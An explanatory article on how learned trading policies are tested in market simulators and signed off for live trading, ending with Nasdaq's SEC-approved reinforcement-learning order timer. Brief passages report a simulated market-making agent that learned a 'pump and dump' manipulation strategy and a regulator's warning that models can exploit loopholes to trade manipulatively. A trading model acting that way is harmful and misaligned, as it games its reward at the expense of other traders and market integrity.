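# Human sign-off and validation when algorithmic trading policies move from simulation to live markets

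## How a trading policy goes from simulator to live market

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to place, change and cancel orders on financial markets with little or no human involvement in each order. Programmers wrote the early programs as explicit rules. Over the past decade or so, firms have also used machine learning to fit parts of these programs to data, and researchers have trained whole trading policies, which are rules that map market conditions to trading actions. Nearly all of that training happens in simulation, because a policy that improves by trial and error needs thousands of attempts, and attempts on a real market cost money. Before the policy may send real orders, someone at a regulated firm has to sign off on it, which means authorising it on the record under their own name.

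### The order book and the cost of a trade

Most large exchanges run a limit order book, an electronic list of every outstanding offer to buy or sell a given stock. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book if nobody matches it. A market order trades immediately at the best available prices. The bid is the highest price a buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept, and traders use the midpoint between them as a reference price. Among orders at the same price, the earliest is filled first.

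Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, work through a real snapshot of Nvidia's order book. Sellers were offering 713 shares at $27.22, and lots of 1,000 and 640 shares at $27.27. Suppose someone sends a limit order to buy 2,500 shares at up to $27.27. The order takes all 2,353 shares on offer, at an average price of about $27.25, and the remaining 147 stay in the book as the new best bid. Its fill rate, the fraction of the order that traded, is 94 percent. The order has used up the lowest offers, so the next buyer faces a higher ask. This effect of a trader's own orders on the price is called market impact. Traders look at the mark-out, the price movement shortly after a trade. If the midpoint is $27.35 a minute later, the mark-out is nearly ten cents a share in the buyer's favour. If the price has dropped instead, the buyer would have done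 better to wait.

Trading programs do two different jobs. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd et al., 2019) gives the example of a pension fund that has decided to hold less of some stock. An investment-decision algorithm makes that kind of choice about what to buy or sell, and when. An execution algorithm tries to carry out the choice cheaply, usually by splitting one large order into many small ones.

Trading cost, fill rate and mark-out suit the execution algorithm. For an algorithm that picks investments, people mostly quote the Sharpe ratio and alpha. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above a risk-free rate by the volatility of returns, so a policy that earns 10 percent a year when cash pays 4 percent, with volatility of 12 percent, has a ratio of 0.5. Alpha is the return beyond what exposure to the market explains:

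alpha = policy's return − [risk-free rate + β × (market's return − risk-free rate)]

where β measures how strongly the policy's returns move with the market's. Take a year in which cash pays 4 percent and the market returns 10. A policy with a β of 1.5 should have earned 13 percent from market exposure alone, and if it earned 12, its alpha is −1 percent. It made a profit, and its owner would have done better with a leveraged index fund.

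### Learning to sell 10,000 shares

An execution policy might have to sell 10,000 shares within 30 minutes, with a reward for a good average price. Selling everything at once would use up the best buy orders in the order book, so the remaining shares would sell at worse and worse prices. Holding out for a high price risks the market falling or no buyer appearing. A simple hand-written rule, TWAP (time-weighted average price), sells equal amounts at equal intervals. A learned policy can instead react to the state of the order book.

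The policy's designers have to define a state, an action and a reward. In the scheme that Nevmyvaka and colleagues published in 2006, the state holds the time left, the number of shares left, counted in coarse blocks of, say, 2,500, and a few market features such as recent volume. The action is a single price at which the policy offers all its remaining shares, replacing its previous order. The reward is the cash received, measured against the midpoint at the start. At the deadline, the policy sells any remaining shares at whatever price buyers offer. If the midpoint is $50.00 at the start and the policy sells 6,000 shares at $49.99 and 4,000 at $49.96, it collects $499,780. The cost is $220 on half a million dollars, or 4.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

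Training then works backwards from the deadline. At the last moment only one action exists, the market order, so the program can calculate its cost in every recorded order book. One step earlier, it tries each possible price against the recorded data and adds the cost of that step to the cost, already known, of the situation that follows. After *n* earlier trials of the same action in the same state, it updates the estimate like this:

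new estimate = (*n* × old estimate + cost of this step + lowest expected cost from the next state) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Repeating this for each earlier minute, back to the first, produces a table that lists the asking price with the lowest trading cost in each state. In replayed order books for three stocks, with orders of up to 10,000 shares and horizons of two and eight minutes, such policies improved on simpler strategies by as much as 50 percent.

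Newer work replaces the table with a neural network. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) trains a policy to buy 20,000 shares in 30 minutes. Every second, the policy either does nothing or buys 20, 40, 60 or 80 shares at market. The reward penalises trades that reach deep into the order book and each share left unbought at the end. Most trades earn a slightly negative reward, and a finished order earns zero from then on, so the design favours finishing early. On average, the policy used 63 percent of its time. An approver who looked only at the average price would not learn why the policy finishes early.

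It is less clear how much of this reaches real trading desks. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, surveyed a sample of high-frequency trading firms in 2022. Its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, found wide use of models that predict a price but no use of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above. Some of the firms thought they might adopt it soon. A small survey from 2022 is weak evidence about practice in 2026.

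### From backtest to retraining

Firms differ in how they name the stages and how strictly they separate them, but the usual sequence starts with the **backtest**, in which a program replays recorded market data and calculates what the policy would have earned. A major advantage is the amount of data available. Nevmyvaka and colleagues cut one year of data into about 45,000 two-minute episodes and kept a further six months for testing. A good result on such held-out data is evidence that the policy learned more than the quirks of its training period. It provides little evidence of how other traders would have responded to the policy's orders, because the recorded traders have already acted. Hafsi and Vittori point out that the price must return to its recorded path after each simulated order, so a replay can reproduce only market impact that vanishes quickly.

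A **market simulator** runs the policy on an imitation exchange, such as the ABIDES software that Hafsi and Vittori used, where artificial traders respond to its orders. Developers can also stage conditions that are rare in the historical record. The value of these tests depends on how lifelike the artificial traders are. Hafsi and Vittori's policy beat TWAP by a statistically significant margin with 24 trend-following traders in the simulation, but not with six. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) also reports beating standard strategies against several kinds of simulated trader, again without any real orders.

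**Paper trading** runs the policy on incoming market data with simulated money. Because the data is new, the policy cannot have been tuned to it. Paper trading also tests the surrounding systems, such as data feeds and order messages, at the speed of the real market. Fills are still simulated, since software at the broker or exchange decides whether an order would have found a counterparty. *FinRL-X*, a software framework for quantitative trading, addresses part of the problem by using the same portfolio instructions in backtests and live trading, but *FinRL-X* (2026) still distinguishes between a system's behaviour in research, paper trading and live trading.

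In a **small live pilot**, the policy sends real orders under tight preset limits on instruments, order sizes, positions and trading venues. The firm sees for the first time how the policy's orders fill in a real queue and with real fees. But small orders barely move the price, so the firm can't use the pilot to measure the impact of full-sized ones. The pilot also yields few observations. Suppose a new policy saves an average of 2 basis points per order, while the cost of a single order has a standard deviation of 30 basis points from chance alone. The firm would need about 900 independent orders before the average saving was two standard errors above zero.

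**Full live use** produces results at full size, which the earlier stages can only approximate. These results arrive slowly and cover only the market conditions that have occurred, so monitoring continues for as long as the policy trades. The next stage is **retraining**, when the developers refit the policy on newer data. The policy's behaviour may change even if the code stays the same, and the live record then applies to a policy that is no longer in use. How many of the earlier stages a firm repeats depends largely on whether it treats the refit as a material change, one big enough to require new testing and approval.

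Simulated and live results differ for several reasons. Market impact makes large orders more expensive in live trading than in a replay of past data. A waiting order may sit behind others in the queue, or fill only when the price is about to move against the trader. The price the policy reacted to may be gone by the time its order arrives. Market conditions change, so a pattern from the training years can fade or reverse. A developer who tries hundreds of versions and keeps the best has partly selected for luck, a bias that statisticians can estimate.

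### Who can approve and who can block

Two documents give a fair picture of how a regulated firm divides the work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is an EU regulation that the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and the largest investment firms, issued a supervisory statement on how it expects them to govern algorithmic trading (PRA, 2018). Both apply to trading algorithms in general, learned or hand-written.

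| Person | Work on the policy | Power over its release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs and trains it, runs the early tests | Can hold it back; cannot pass it alone |
| Trader | Uses it and watches its orders in real time | Signs off for the trading desk; acts when something goes wrong |
| Risk manager | Assesses possible losses, sets limits, drafts the yearly validation report | Can refuse sign-off, restrict trading or tighten limits |
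| Compliance officer | Checks it against market-abuse law and exchange rules | Can challenge the developers and refuse sign-off |
| Independent validator | Tests it without having built it | Can fail it, which stops the approval |
| Internal auditor | Checks afterwards that the others did their jobs | Reports failings; normally has no vote on a release |
| Accountable senior manager | Answers to the regulator for the firm's algorithmic trading | Can withhold approval or have trading stopped |

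A person designated by senior management gives the final authorisation, and this need not be the senior manager in the last row. Before that, the PRA expects each algorithm to have named owners and every relevant function to have signed off on the risks in its own area, so any one of them can hold up a release by refusing. It also expects a competent team that took no part in writing the code to test it. Small firms may merge some of these roles. The European Commission's regulation requires internal audit to check the validation report only if the firm has an audit function.

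Formal powers also depend on how well the people who hold them understand the algorithms. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten trading firms and describes compliance staff at some of them who knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them effectively.

### What the approver is being asked

"Does it work?" can mean three different things to the person who signs, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

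The main safety concerns are that a policy will send a flood of mistaken orders or keep trading during a market panic when it should stop. Developers can test for these problems in simulation by staging a crash or cutting off the data feed. Pre-trade controls also help by automatically blocking any order above a set size or outside a set price range. They work whether or not anyone understands the policy behind the order. A kill function lets staff cancel all outstanding orders at once.

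A policy trained to get a good average price may still break the rules, because its reward does not penalize market manipulation. Nevmyvaka and colleagues assumed during training that the policy's orders had no effect on other traders, so the policy could not learn that fooling them is profitable. A policy trained in a simulator where other traders respond might learn this. A more recent AFM summary on AI in capital markets lists among its concrete risks that models can find loopholes and end up trading manipulatively. A high simulated profit is not evidence that a policy follows the rules, and could even be a result of manipulation.

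Whether the policy will make money is the hardest of the three questions to settle in simulation, because the answer depends on small price differences that market impact, delay and luck can easily outweigh. Profitability is also largely the firm's own concern. Under the European Commission's regulation, a firm's testing methods must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it complies with the regulation and the trading venue's rules, and that it does not contribute to disorderly markets. The methods must also address performance, but these requirements do not include making a profit, so a policy can pass every required test and still lose money steadily.

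The cases below each address only some of these questions. Knight Capital's 2012 loss concerns safety, while *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which took trading methods from backtest to paper trading to real money, is almost entirely about profit.

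## ABIDES and other simulated markets

Market simulators fall into two main groups. A replay simulator rebuilds the order book from recorded messages, as in a backtest, so other traders cannot react to the policy's orders. An agent-based simulator, such as ABIDES, replaces the recording with programmed traders that can react.

Cheridito and Weiss separate two effects of an order. Direct impact comes from using up orders on the other side of the book, while indirect impact comes from other traders changing their behaviour in response. A replay can show only the direct impact.

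### The 10,000-share sale in both kinds of market

This example uses invented numbers for the sale of 10,000 shares from the previous section. The midpoint starts at $50.00, and the policy sells a block of 1,000 shares every three minutes. In the recorded data the price stays flat, and before each block, buyers are bidding for 600 shares at $49.99 and 400 at $49.98. Each block brings in $49,986, and the whole order brings in $499,860. The sale costs $140, or 2.8 basis points, relative to the starting midpoint.

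Now suppose that buyers react to each block by lowering their bids two cents, and that the bids recover by one cent before the next block. The second block then sells for one cent a share less than in the replay, the third for two cents less, and the tenth for nine cents less. These differences add $450, so the sale costs $590, or 11.8 basis points, which is more than four times the cost in the replay.

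A replay can also rank two schedules wrongly. If the policy sent its ten blocks one second apart, a simple replay that reads a fresh recorded book each time would still show a cost of $140, as long as the recorded quotes stayed the same. In a real market, buyers would have almost no time to return between blocks. Training on such data would not reward a policy for slowing down.

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares replayed and agent-based markets using a simple hand-written trader that sends one large market order. In the replay of an hour of recorded orders, the trader bought or sold twice the number of shares available at the best price, in 100 runs for each direction. The midpoint jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. In an agent-based market with 100 programmed traders, the midpoint settled at a new level, because the order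 had changed how many shares the other traders held and so the prices they would offer. Nobody can observe what a real market would have done without the order, and Balch and colleagues did not declare either method better, though they thought the agent-based result closer to existing models of market impact.

A limit order can move the price even while it is still waiting in the book. Cheridito and Weiss simulated a sell limit order of 60 lots in a market where about 100 lots normally trade over the same period. Averaged over 10,000 simulations, the price fell much further when the market included traders who respond to an imbalance between buy and sell orders.

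### How ABIDES works

Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) designed ABIDES, a free, open-source simulator, for research on trading agents. Its central program, the kernel, keeps simulated time in nanoseconds and delivers every message between participants in order of arrival.

The exchange is one of these participants. It keeps the order book, matches orders and replies to requests for quotes. Traders cannot see the book directly, so they have to send a request and wait for the reply.

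Messages take time to travel, and traders take time to compute. Suppose the exchange's reply takes one millisecond to reach the policy, the policy's neural network needs two milliseconds, and the order takes one millisecond to travel back. When the order arrives, the order book is four milliseconds newer than the one the policy saw, and other traders may have already taken the price.

The background traders follow hand-written rules. In the original version, each trader wakes up at intervals, cancels its unfilled orders and requests the last price. It then receives a deliberately inexact reading of the historical price, updates its estimate of the stock's value, and places a limit order that would profit if the simulated price moved towards that estimate. The historical data therefore guides the simulated price, while the traders can still respond to new orders.

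Researchers can also use ABIDES to run the same day twice, with and without one order, which is impossible on a real exchange. Every trader draws random numbers from its own sequence, so researchers can attribute any difference between the runs to that order. Byrd and colleagues used this method to study a large purchase of IBM shares at 10:00 on 30 September 2008. As the order grew from 30 to 190 percent of the nearby shares on offer, the buyer's average profit rose from $2,633 to $12,502 because the purchase itself had raised the price, but profit per share fell from $2.14 to $1.60.

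*ABIDES-Gym* (2021) connects the simulator to the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning so that policies can be trained in it. Each time the policy wakes, it receives a description of the market and picks an action. The other traders then act until the policy next wakes, when the program calculates the reward. An episode is one complete sale or purchase, and training runs many episodes with different random numbers.

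### An execution policy trained in ABIDES

Hafsi and Vittori's learned policy, described in the previous section, buys 20,000 shares within 30 minutes in a simulated market. That market contains 1,000 noise traders, who trade at random; 102 value traders, who trade on an estimate of what the stock is worth; and 12 momentum traders, who follow recent price trends. Market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time, update their quotes every second. The policy's inputs are the best prices, the balance of buy and sell orders, the shares left to buy, and the time remaining.

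Hafsi and Vittori compared their trading policy with TWAP and two strategies that choose order sizes at random, one of which stays inactive more often. Their score measures the price paid against the starting price, and a higher score is better.

| Strategy | Average score | Variance | Share of the 30 minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 63% |
| TWAP | −0.0321 | 0.0014 | 99.8% |
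| Mostly inactive, otherwise random | −0.0106 | 0.0030 | 77% |
| Random | −0.0160 | 0.0010 | 58% |

The learned policy has the best average, but both random strategies also beat TWAP, which banks and hedge funds use. An approver should ask why. Steady buying may be unusually expensive in this simulated market, or finishing early unusually cheap, and either would also help the learned policy.

The lead over the mostly inactive strategy is also less certain than the averages suggest. Hafsi and Vittori report significance tests, with 50 runs per strategy, for markets with other numbers of traders. The same test applied to the numbers above gives a t-statistic of about 1.2, below the 1.66 needed for significance. The policy also behaved differently with different populations, using 92 percent of its time with six momentum traders and 51 percent with 24. Nobody knows which of these populations,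 if any, resembles the market for a given stock.

### Market makers trained in simulation

A market maker earns the difference between its buying and selling prices and risks a loss on the shares it holds in the meantime. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to do this in ABIDES. The first experiments tested one learned market maker alone and then several in competition, with results averaged over 250 simulations. Later experiments varied the weight of inventory in the reward from 0 to 100 and compared the agents with baseline strategies by the market value of their cash and stock. Fernández Vicente also trained separate agents against zero, one, five and seven rival market makers. This last test is useful to an approver because a simulator with too few competitors can make quoting look more profitable than it is.

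A policy trained in a simulated market that responds to its orders can learn to manipulate prices. *An Impulse Control Approach to Market Making in a Hawkes LOB Market* (2025) reports a case in a model of an order book where orders arrive in clusters. One agent was supposed to provide quotes but settled on a "pump and dump" strategy that relied heavily on market orders. The term usually means driving up a price in order to sell at the higher level. The paper's next agent could not place market orders. A firm could keep the same restriction in live trading, where it would hold even if the simulation results were misleading.

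### What the realism tests compare

Researchers often judge a simulator by stylised facts, which are statistical patterns that recur across many stocks, markets and periods. Vyetrenko and colleagues catalogued these facts and tested two versions of ABIDES against them. One contained 100 traders who ignore the order book and trade at random around a private estimate of value. The other mixed 50 of these with a market maker, 24 momentum traders and 25 traders who use recent orders to estimate whether a price will be accepted. The historical data were one-minute returns from 2011 for 50 US stocks, with a new sample of stocks each day, and the order book for JPMorgan's stock from June 2019.

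| Pattern | Real markets | ABIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme returns | More common than a normal distribution predicts | Both versions show this; the mixed one comes closer |
| Link between one return and the next | Close to zero in most cases | Both versions fail |
| Volatility | Turbulent periods cluster together | The link between past and present volatility fades with time, as in the historical data |
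| Volume and volatility | Usually rise together | Neither version matches the historical spread of correlations |
| Trading over the day | Busiest at the open and close | The mixed version shows the reverse |
| Time between orders | Follows a known statistical distribution | Far too many gaps near zero in the mixed version |

A failed test can reveal a specific weakness. If trading in the simulator is quietest at the open, the simulator is unsuitable for judging a policy that trades then. A pass is harder to interpret. A simulator may produce extreme returns as real markets do, but random traders can produce them too, so they may come from the rules of the order book and reveal little about whether the simulated traders behave like real ones.

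The catalogue includes market impact and gives a formula relating the imbalance between buying and selling to price movement. Market impact is the most important entry for a policy that trades large quantities, but Vyetrenko and colleagues did not include it in their tests.

### Realistic data, wrong response

A replay of real data matches every statistical pattern of that data but does not respond to the policy. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *LOB-Impact Benchmark* to show that a simulator needs a separate test for its response to orders. They examined five neural networks that generate order messages one after another for five Nasdaq stocks. In each simulated market, they placed a large order split into 100 small ones, which made up about 10 percent of market orders during the execution.

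Their yardstick is the square-root law, a regularity that researchers have documented for shares, futures and currencies:

price impact = daily volatility × *Y* × (order size ÷ daily volume)^0.5

where *Y* is a constant of about 0.5. If daily volatility is 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by about 10 basis points, and an order four times as large moves it by about 20. The exponent of 0.5 is what makes impact grow more slowly than order size.

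In the neural simulators, the exponent ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. Quadrupling the order size would therefore multiply the impact by 2.4 to 5.4, compared with 2 under the square-root law. A simulator at the upper end of this range would exaggerate the extra cost of large orders, whereas a replay understates it.

The benchmark also checks where the response comes from. It runs each test a second time with the inserted orders hidden from the neural network, although they still trade in the simulated book. The difference between the two runs measures how the generated traders react, separately from the mechanical effect of removing orders. Earlier tests did not separate these effects. For example, *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive*, a 2025 paper on a data-driven simulator, fitted an exponent of 0.55 to the peak impact of an order split into ten parts. This is close to the law but does not show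 why the price moved.

In real markets, an order's price impact decays after the order is complete, falling to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the order's duration and to about half after ten times. Nigmatulin and colleagues could not detect this decay in any of the neural simulators, which they tentatively attribute to how little past data the networks take into account. A policy trained in these simulators would gain nothing by pausing to let the price recover.

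### Calibration, randomisation and real data

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its output resembles real data. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) does this with one day of Hang Seng index futures data, containing 3.4 million order messages and 85,000 trades. The data show when orders arrived and how large they were, but not why anyone sent them, so the model's settings for trader behaviour have to be found by searching for values that bring the simulated market close to the historical one. Several sets of behaviour might fit the same day, and they could respond differently to a new trading policy.

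Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, calibrate their simulator on two years of data ending in December 2025 and model market impact explicitly. The simulator keeps a running total of recent buying and selling, in which older trades count for less, and uses it to make trades in the opposite direction more likely. During a large purchase, each additional share raises the price by less, and the price later falls part of the way back. Without this mechanism, they write, a simulator "overstates profits and understates risk." In their case studies, profitability became very sensitive to the details of execution. The simulator is designed for stocks with a large minimum price step relative to their price. They tested it on four that trade around $30, so the calibration may not apply to other stocks.

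Domain randomisation trains the policy across many versions of the simulator, so that it cannot depend on the quirks of one. *SAiFE-gym* (2026) applies the idea to automated market makers, which are programs that trade from a pool of assets and have no order book. It draws two market parameters at random for each group of training episodes, one between 0.01 and 0.05 and the other between 300 and 600, so the policy has to do reasonably well across both ranges. This protects against wrong values for those two parameters, but not against a mistake that every version shares, such as simulated traders who never react.

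Real data can also enter the simulation directly. *EvoMarket* (2026) compares its simulated order book with recorded ones at regular checkpoints and sends orders to correct the differences, largest first. This takes much less computation than rerunning the simulation with different settings. But if the corrections continue while a policy trades, they may push the price back to its recorded path and erase the policy's impact, which would bring back the weakness of replay.

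Another problem with training on recorded prices is that a policy can memorise them, as Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023) show in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*. One of their policies learned to sell almost all its shares at the highest price in the training data, which does not help on a new day. Running more simulations did not solve this, because the number of recorded price histories stayed the same. They then trained the policy on a compressed description of the market that predicts broad features of future prices, such as trend and volatility. This improved results on unseen data, though still in a simulator built from historical order books.

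Real orders would be a stronger test of these remedies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Nevmyvaka and colleagues' 2006 work as a confirmed field deployment, because they evaluated it on historical data. Nasdaq's simulation of its own order book, covered next, was followed by a learned system on a live exchange.

### Questions about the simulator

A person who has to sign off on a policy can ask about the simulator without understanding the neural network inside the policy.

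- How far does the price move after an order of the size we intend to trade, and how much of that remains ten minutes later? The developers should show the same simulation with and without the order, next to records of the firm's own past orders.
- How well does a random strategy do? If it beats the strategy the desk uses today, the developers need to explain that before they present the learned policy's score.
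- Did anyone test the policy in a simulator other than the one it trained in, with different traders and preferably written by different people?
- How many trading days went into the calibration? Nigmatulin and colleagues found that with fewer than five, the estimated range for the impact exponent often looked precise but contained the full-sample value only 40 to 68 percent of the time. Extra simulation runs did not make up for missing days.
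- When did the developers last recalibrate? Noble and colleagues found that the mix of order types stayed stable across six-month periods while the pace of trading shifted.
- Does the policy profit from price movements that it caused itself? The compliance officer should see those trades.
- Are the simulated delays those of the firm's own systems? Noble and colleagues cite an estimate that races between traders reacting to the same signal account for about 20 percent of volume on major exchanges, and a simulator without realistic delays may let the policy win races it would lose.

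## Nasdaq's learned order timer

Nasdaq trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulation of part of its order book and then deployed it on the live exchange. The model sets how long orders of one type, called Dynamic M-ELO, must wait before they can trade, but it does not trade itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock exchanges, approved it on 7 September 2023. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) contains Nasdaq's description of the system and its simulated results, followed by the SEC's reasons for accepting them.

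### Why an order would wait

Nasdaq introduced the Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO) in 2018 for investors who care more about price than speed. Other traders cannot see the order, and its price follows the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask across the US market. It can trade only with other M-ELOs, and only after a waiting period. A second version, introduced in 2019, can also trade with some ordinary midpoint orders that have waited as long.

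Suppose the bid is $50.00, the ask is $50.02, and a pension fund has an order to buy 1,000 shares at the midpoint of $50.01. A fast trader notices that the price is about to fall and tries to sell to the fund before the quotes change. If the order trades immediately, the fund pays $50.01, and when the midpoint drops to $49.99 a moment later, the mark-out is two cents a share against the fund, or $20 on the order. If the seller's order has to wait, the quotes will probably have changed before it can trade, and the fund will pay $49.99. Traders call the risk of trading with someone better informed adverse selection, and it arises because those most eager to trade may know something the other side doesn't.

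The fund may also lose trades by waiting, since a seller may go elsewhere. Nasdaq first set the wait at half a second. Users told the exchange that this was too long for stocks that usually trade faster, and in 2020 Nasdaq cut it to 10 milliseconds. Before the change, it recalculated past M-ELO trades as if the wait had been shorter, and found that mark-outs would have worsened by an average of 0.10 basis points, or 50 cents on a $50,000 order.

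Some users then said that even 10 milliseconds could be too long. Nasdaq concluded that a shorter wait was enough when prices were calm but would expose investors when prices were volatile. It asked its machine-learning group to build a timer that could distinguish between the two conditions.

### Training on the first quarter of 2022

The group built a simulated M-ELO book from data for the first quarter of 2022. It covered 380 of the 6,257 M-ELO symbols (the ticker codes of shares and funds), including both heavily and lightly traded ones. These 380 accounted for about 67 percent of M-ELO volume, so the average symbol in the training set had about 31 times the volume of the average symbol outside it.

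Every 30 seconds, for each symbol, the model reads 142 categories of data drawn from public quotes and the M-ELO book. It then leaves the wait unchanged, or raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds. The reward is higher when fill rates rise or mark-outs shrink compared with a historical simulation. The group would have preferred to set a new wait for every incoming order, but such a model was too hard to train and too slow for an exchange that works in nanoseconds. The group considered updating every 15 to 30 seconds and chose 30 to give the model the best chance to learn.

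Nasdaq started from a published algorithm, the Double Deep Q-Network, and modified its training procedure. In the published version, a neural network replaces the table in Nevmyvaka and colleagues' scheme, and training still adds the result of each step to the estimated value of the best next action. Always using the highest estimate would overstate that value. For example, if all five actions are really worth 1.0, random errors might make the highest estimate 1.2. The "double" algorithm corrects for this by picking the best next action with one network and taking its value from a second, whose errors are different.

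The trained model tended to lengthen the wait when quotes became more volatile, the gap between bid and ask widened, or more firms placed sell orders. It tended to shorten the wait when trades grew larger or more buy orders were waiting. Nasdaq tried versions that favoured fill rates, mark-outs or a blend of the two, and chose a blend. In Nasdaq's white paper on the system, Kafkes, Ruiz and colleagues argue that a timer can improve fill rates and mark-outs at once, whereas earlier research had treated them as a simple trade-off.

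More simulation cannot remove one limitation of the training data, which is that every firm that sent an M-ELO in early 2022 knew the wait was 10 milliseconds. A simulator can recalculate which of those orders would have matched after one millisecond, but it is much harder to estimate which orders the firms would have sent or cancelled if they had known the wait was shorter. Replay simulators have a similar weakness.

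### Adding fill rates to mark-outs

In the simulation, the learned timer raised fill rates by 20.3 percent and reduced mark-outs by 11.4 percent compared with the fixed 10-millisecond wait. Nasdaq added the two figures and reported an average combined improvement of 31.7 percent.

The 31.7 percent sum does not measure a gain in any single quantity. Suppose an investor wants to buy 1,000 shares at $50, and the old timer fills half the order with an average mark-out of 0.20 basis points against the investor. With the simulated improvements, the investor gets about 602 shares, and the mark-out falls to about 0.18 basis points. The loss per share is 11 percent smaller, but the total loss rises from 50 cents to 53 cents because the investor has bought more shares. The investor may well be happy with this, since getting 102 more shares at the midpoint could easily be worth three cents.

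The sum also doesn't show which of the two measures improved. A model that raised fill rates by 40 percent and made mark-outs 8.3 percent worse would get the same score, 31.7. That model might suit a fund that must finish buying today but be worse than the old timer for one that can wait.

The day after the approval, before any real order had used the new timer, Nasdaq (2023) advertised an average combined improvement of "over 30%" in testing. In the same press release, it wrote that the order type "has shown" the two separate gains, without repeating that they came from tests.

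### What the SEC reviewed

A US stock exchange must file rule changes with the SEC and show that they comply with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Among other things, the rules must be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation and to protect investors, and they must not discriminate unfairly between customers or burden competition unnecessarily. The SEC therefore had to decide whether Nasdaq had explained the timer well enough and whether the timer was fair and safe. It did not have to decide whether the simulated gains would appear in live trading, because the Act does not require a rule change to raise fill rates.

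Nasdaq filed its proposal in December 2022 and amended it twice before the approval. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2023) summarises the first amendment, from March 2023. In it, Nasdaq listed all 142 categories of data, described the retraining and the kinds of change for which it would seek approval, promised to publish performance data regularly, and argued that the timer would follow rules disclosed in advance. In the second amendment, from July, Nasdaq defined the model's role in the rule text, explained the data list in simpler terms, acknowledged that the SEC's regulation on the reliability of exchange systems applied, and expanded its legal arguments on fairness and discretion. None of these additions changed how the timer works.

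Nasdaq made some of its disclosures in response to outside pressure. The SEC names two critics, R. T. Leuchtkafer, who wrote four letters during the review, and Joseph Saluzzi of Themis. Both asked Nasdaq to reveal all the data categories. When Nasdaq did, Leuchtkafer objected that the list contained unexplained terms such as "synthetic mark-out", and Nasdaq rewrote the descriptions and added a glossary.

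The white paper defined the two goals and included a simplified version of the training program and a study of how individual inputs affected the results. The SEC still conceded that the model was so complex that its complete details were "not readily intelligible" for most purposes, and that neither Nasdaq nor anyone else could easily predict the exact wait for a given symbol at a given time. It approved the timer anyway, largely because Nasdaq had set firm limits on what the model could do.

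### The limits around the model

| Situation | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Market opening | 1.25 milliseconds for every symbol |
| Normal trading | 0.25 to 2.50 milliseconds |
| Each scheduled change | At most 0.50 milliseconds up or down, every 30 seconds |
| Extraordinary instability | 12 milliseconds, for at least 750 milliseconds |
| After a trading halt, or if the model's signal fails | 12 milliseconds until the next scheduled change |

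The timer moves in steps of 0.25 milliseconds, which leaves only ten possible waits in normal trading. An approver who doesn't understand the neural network can still ask what would happen if the timer stuck at any one of them all day, and developers can test each as a fixed wait. The model makes almost 4.9 million decisions a day, one every 30 seconds for each of 6,257 symbols, so nobody could review them individually.

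Much of the change has nothing to do with learning. The longest wait the limits allow in normal trading is a quarter of the old one, so when the SEC accepted the range, it accepted a shorter wait for every M-ELO in normal conditions, whatever value the model set.

A hand-written rule takes over when prices become unstable. Each time the best bid or ask changes, the system compares the highest and lowest midpoints of the previous three seconds. If the difference exceeds a threshold for that symbol, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds. That period restarts with each later quote if the difference still exceeds the threshold. In Nasdaq's example, the threshold is three cents, and a midpoint range of $10.00 to $10.05 raises the wait from 1.5 to 12 milliseconds.

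Nasdaq sets the threshold each day so that the rule would have been active for about one percent of the previous trading day, or just under four minutes. This adapts the threshold to each stock, but it depends on the two days being similar. After a turbulent day the threshold is high, and the rule will not respond to swings that would have triggered it a day earlier. After a quiet day the rule may trigger too often, in which case investors miss some fills but face no added risk.

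Nasdaq also had to handle orders already waiting when the timer changes. If an order has waited one of its two milliseconds and the wait drops to 1.5, it waits only another half millisecond. Otherwise, a newer order with the shorter wait could overtake it.

### Approving next week's model in advance

Nasdaq retrains the model every week, outside trading hours, on newer data. Each retraining starts from the existing model and keeps the same inputs and goals, but the weight given to each input can change. Nasdaq discards the retrained version unless it performs better than the current one on the two goals. Between retrainings the model is fixed, so the same inputs for the same symbol should produce the same wait.

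The SEC agreed that Nasdaq could do this without filing a new proposal each time. Nasdaq must seek approval before it changes any of the following:

- the data categories the model reads
- the conditions under which the wait may change, and how often
- the range of waits and the size of each step
- the procedure for unstable markets

The legal reasoning is that the approved rule already implies the weekly adjustments, because it fixes the inputs, the goals and the limits. Nasdaq promised to keep a copy of every version of the model for the SEC to inspect. It also promised to review the model periodically for bias and to warn traders before releasing a version that it expects to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10 percent or more.

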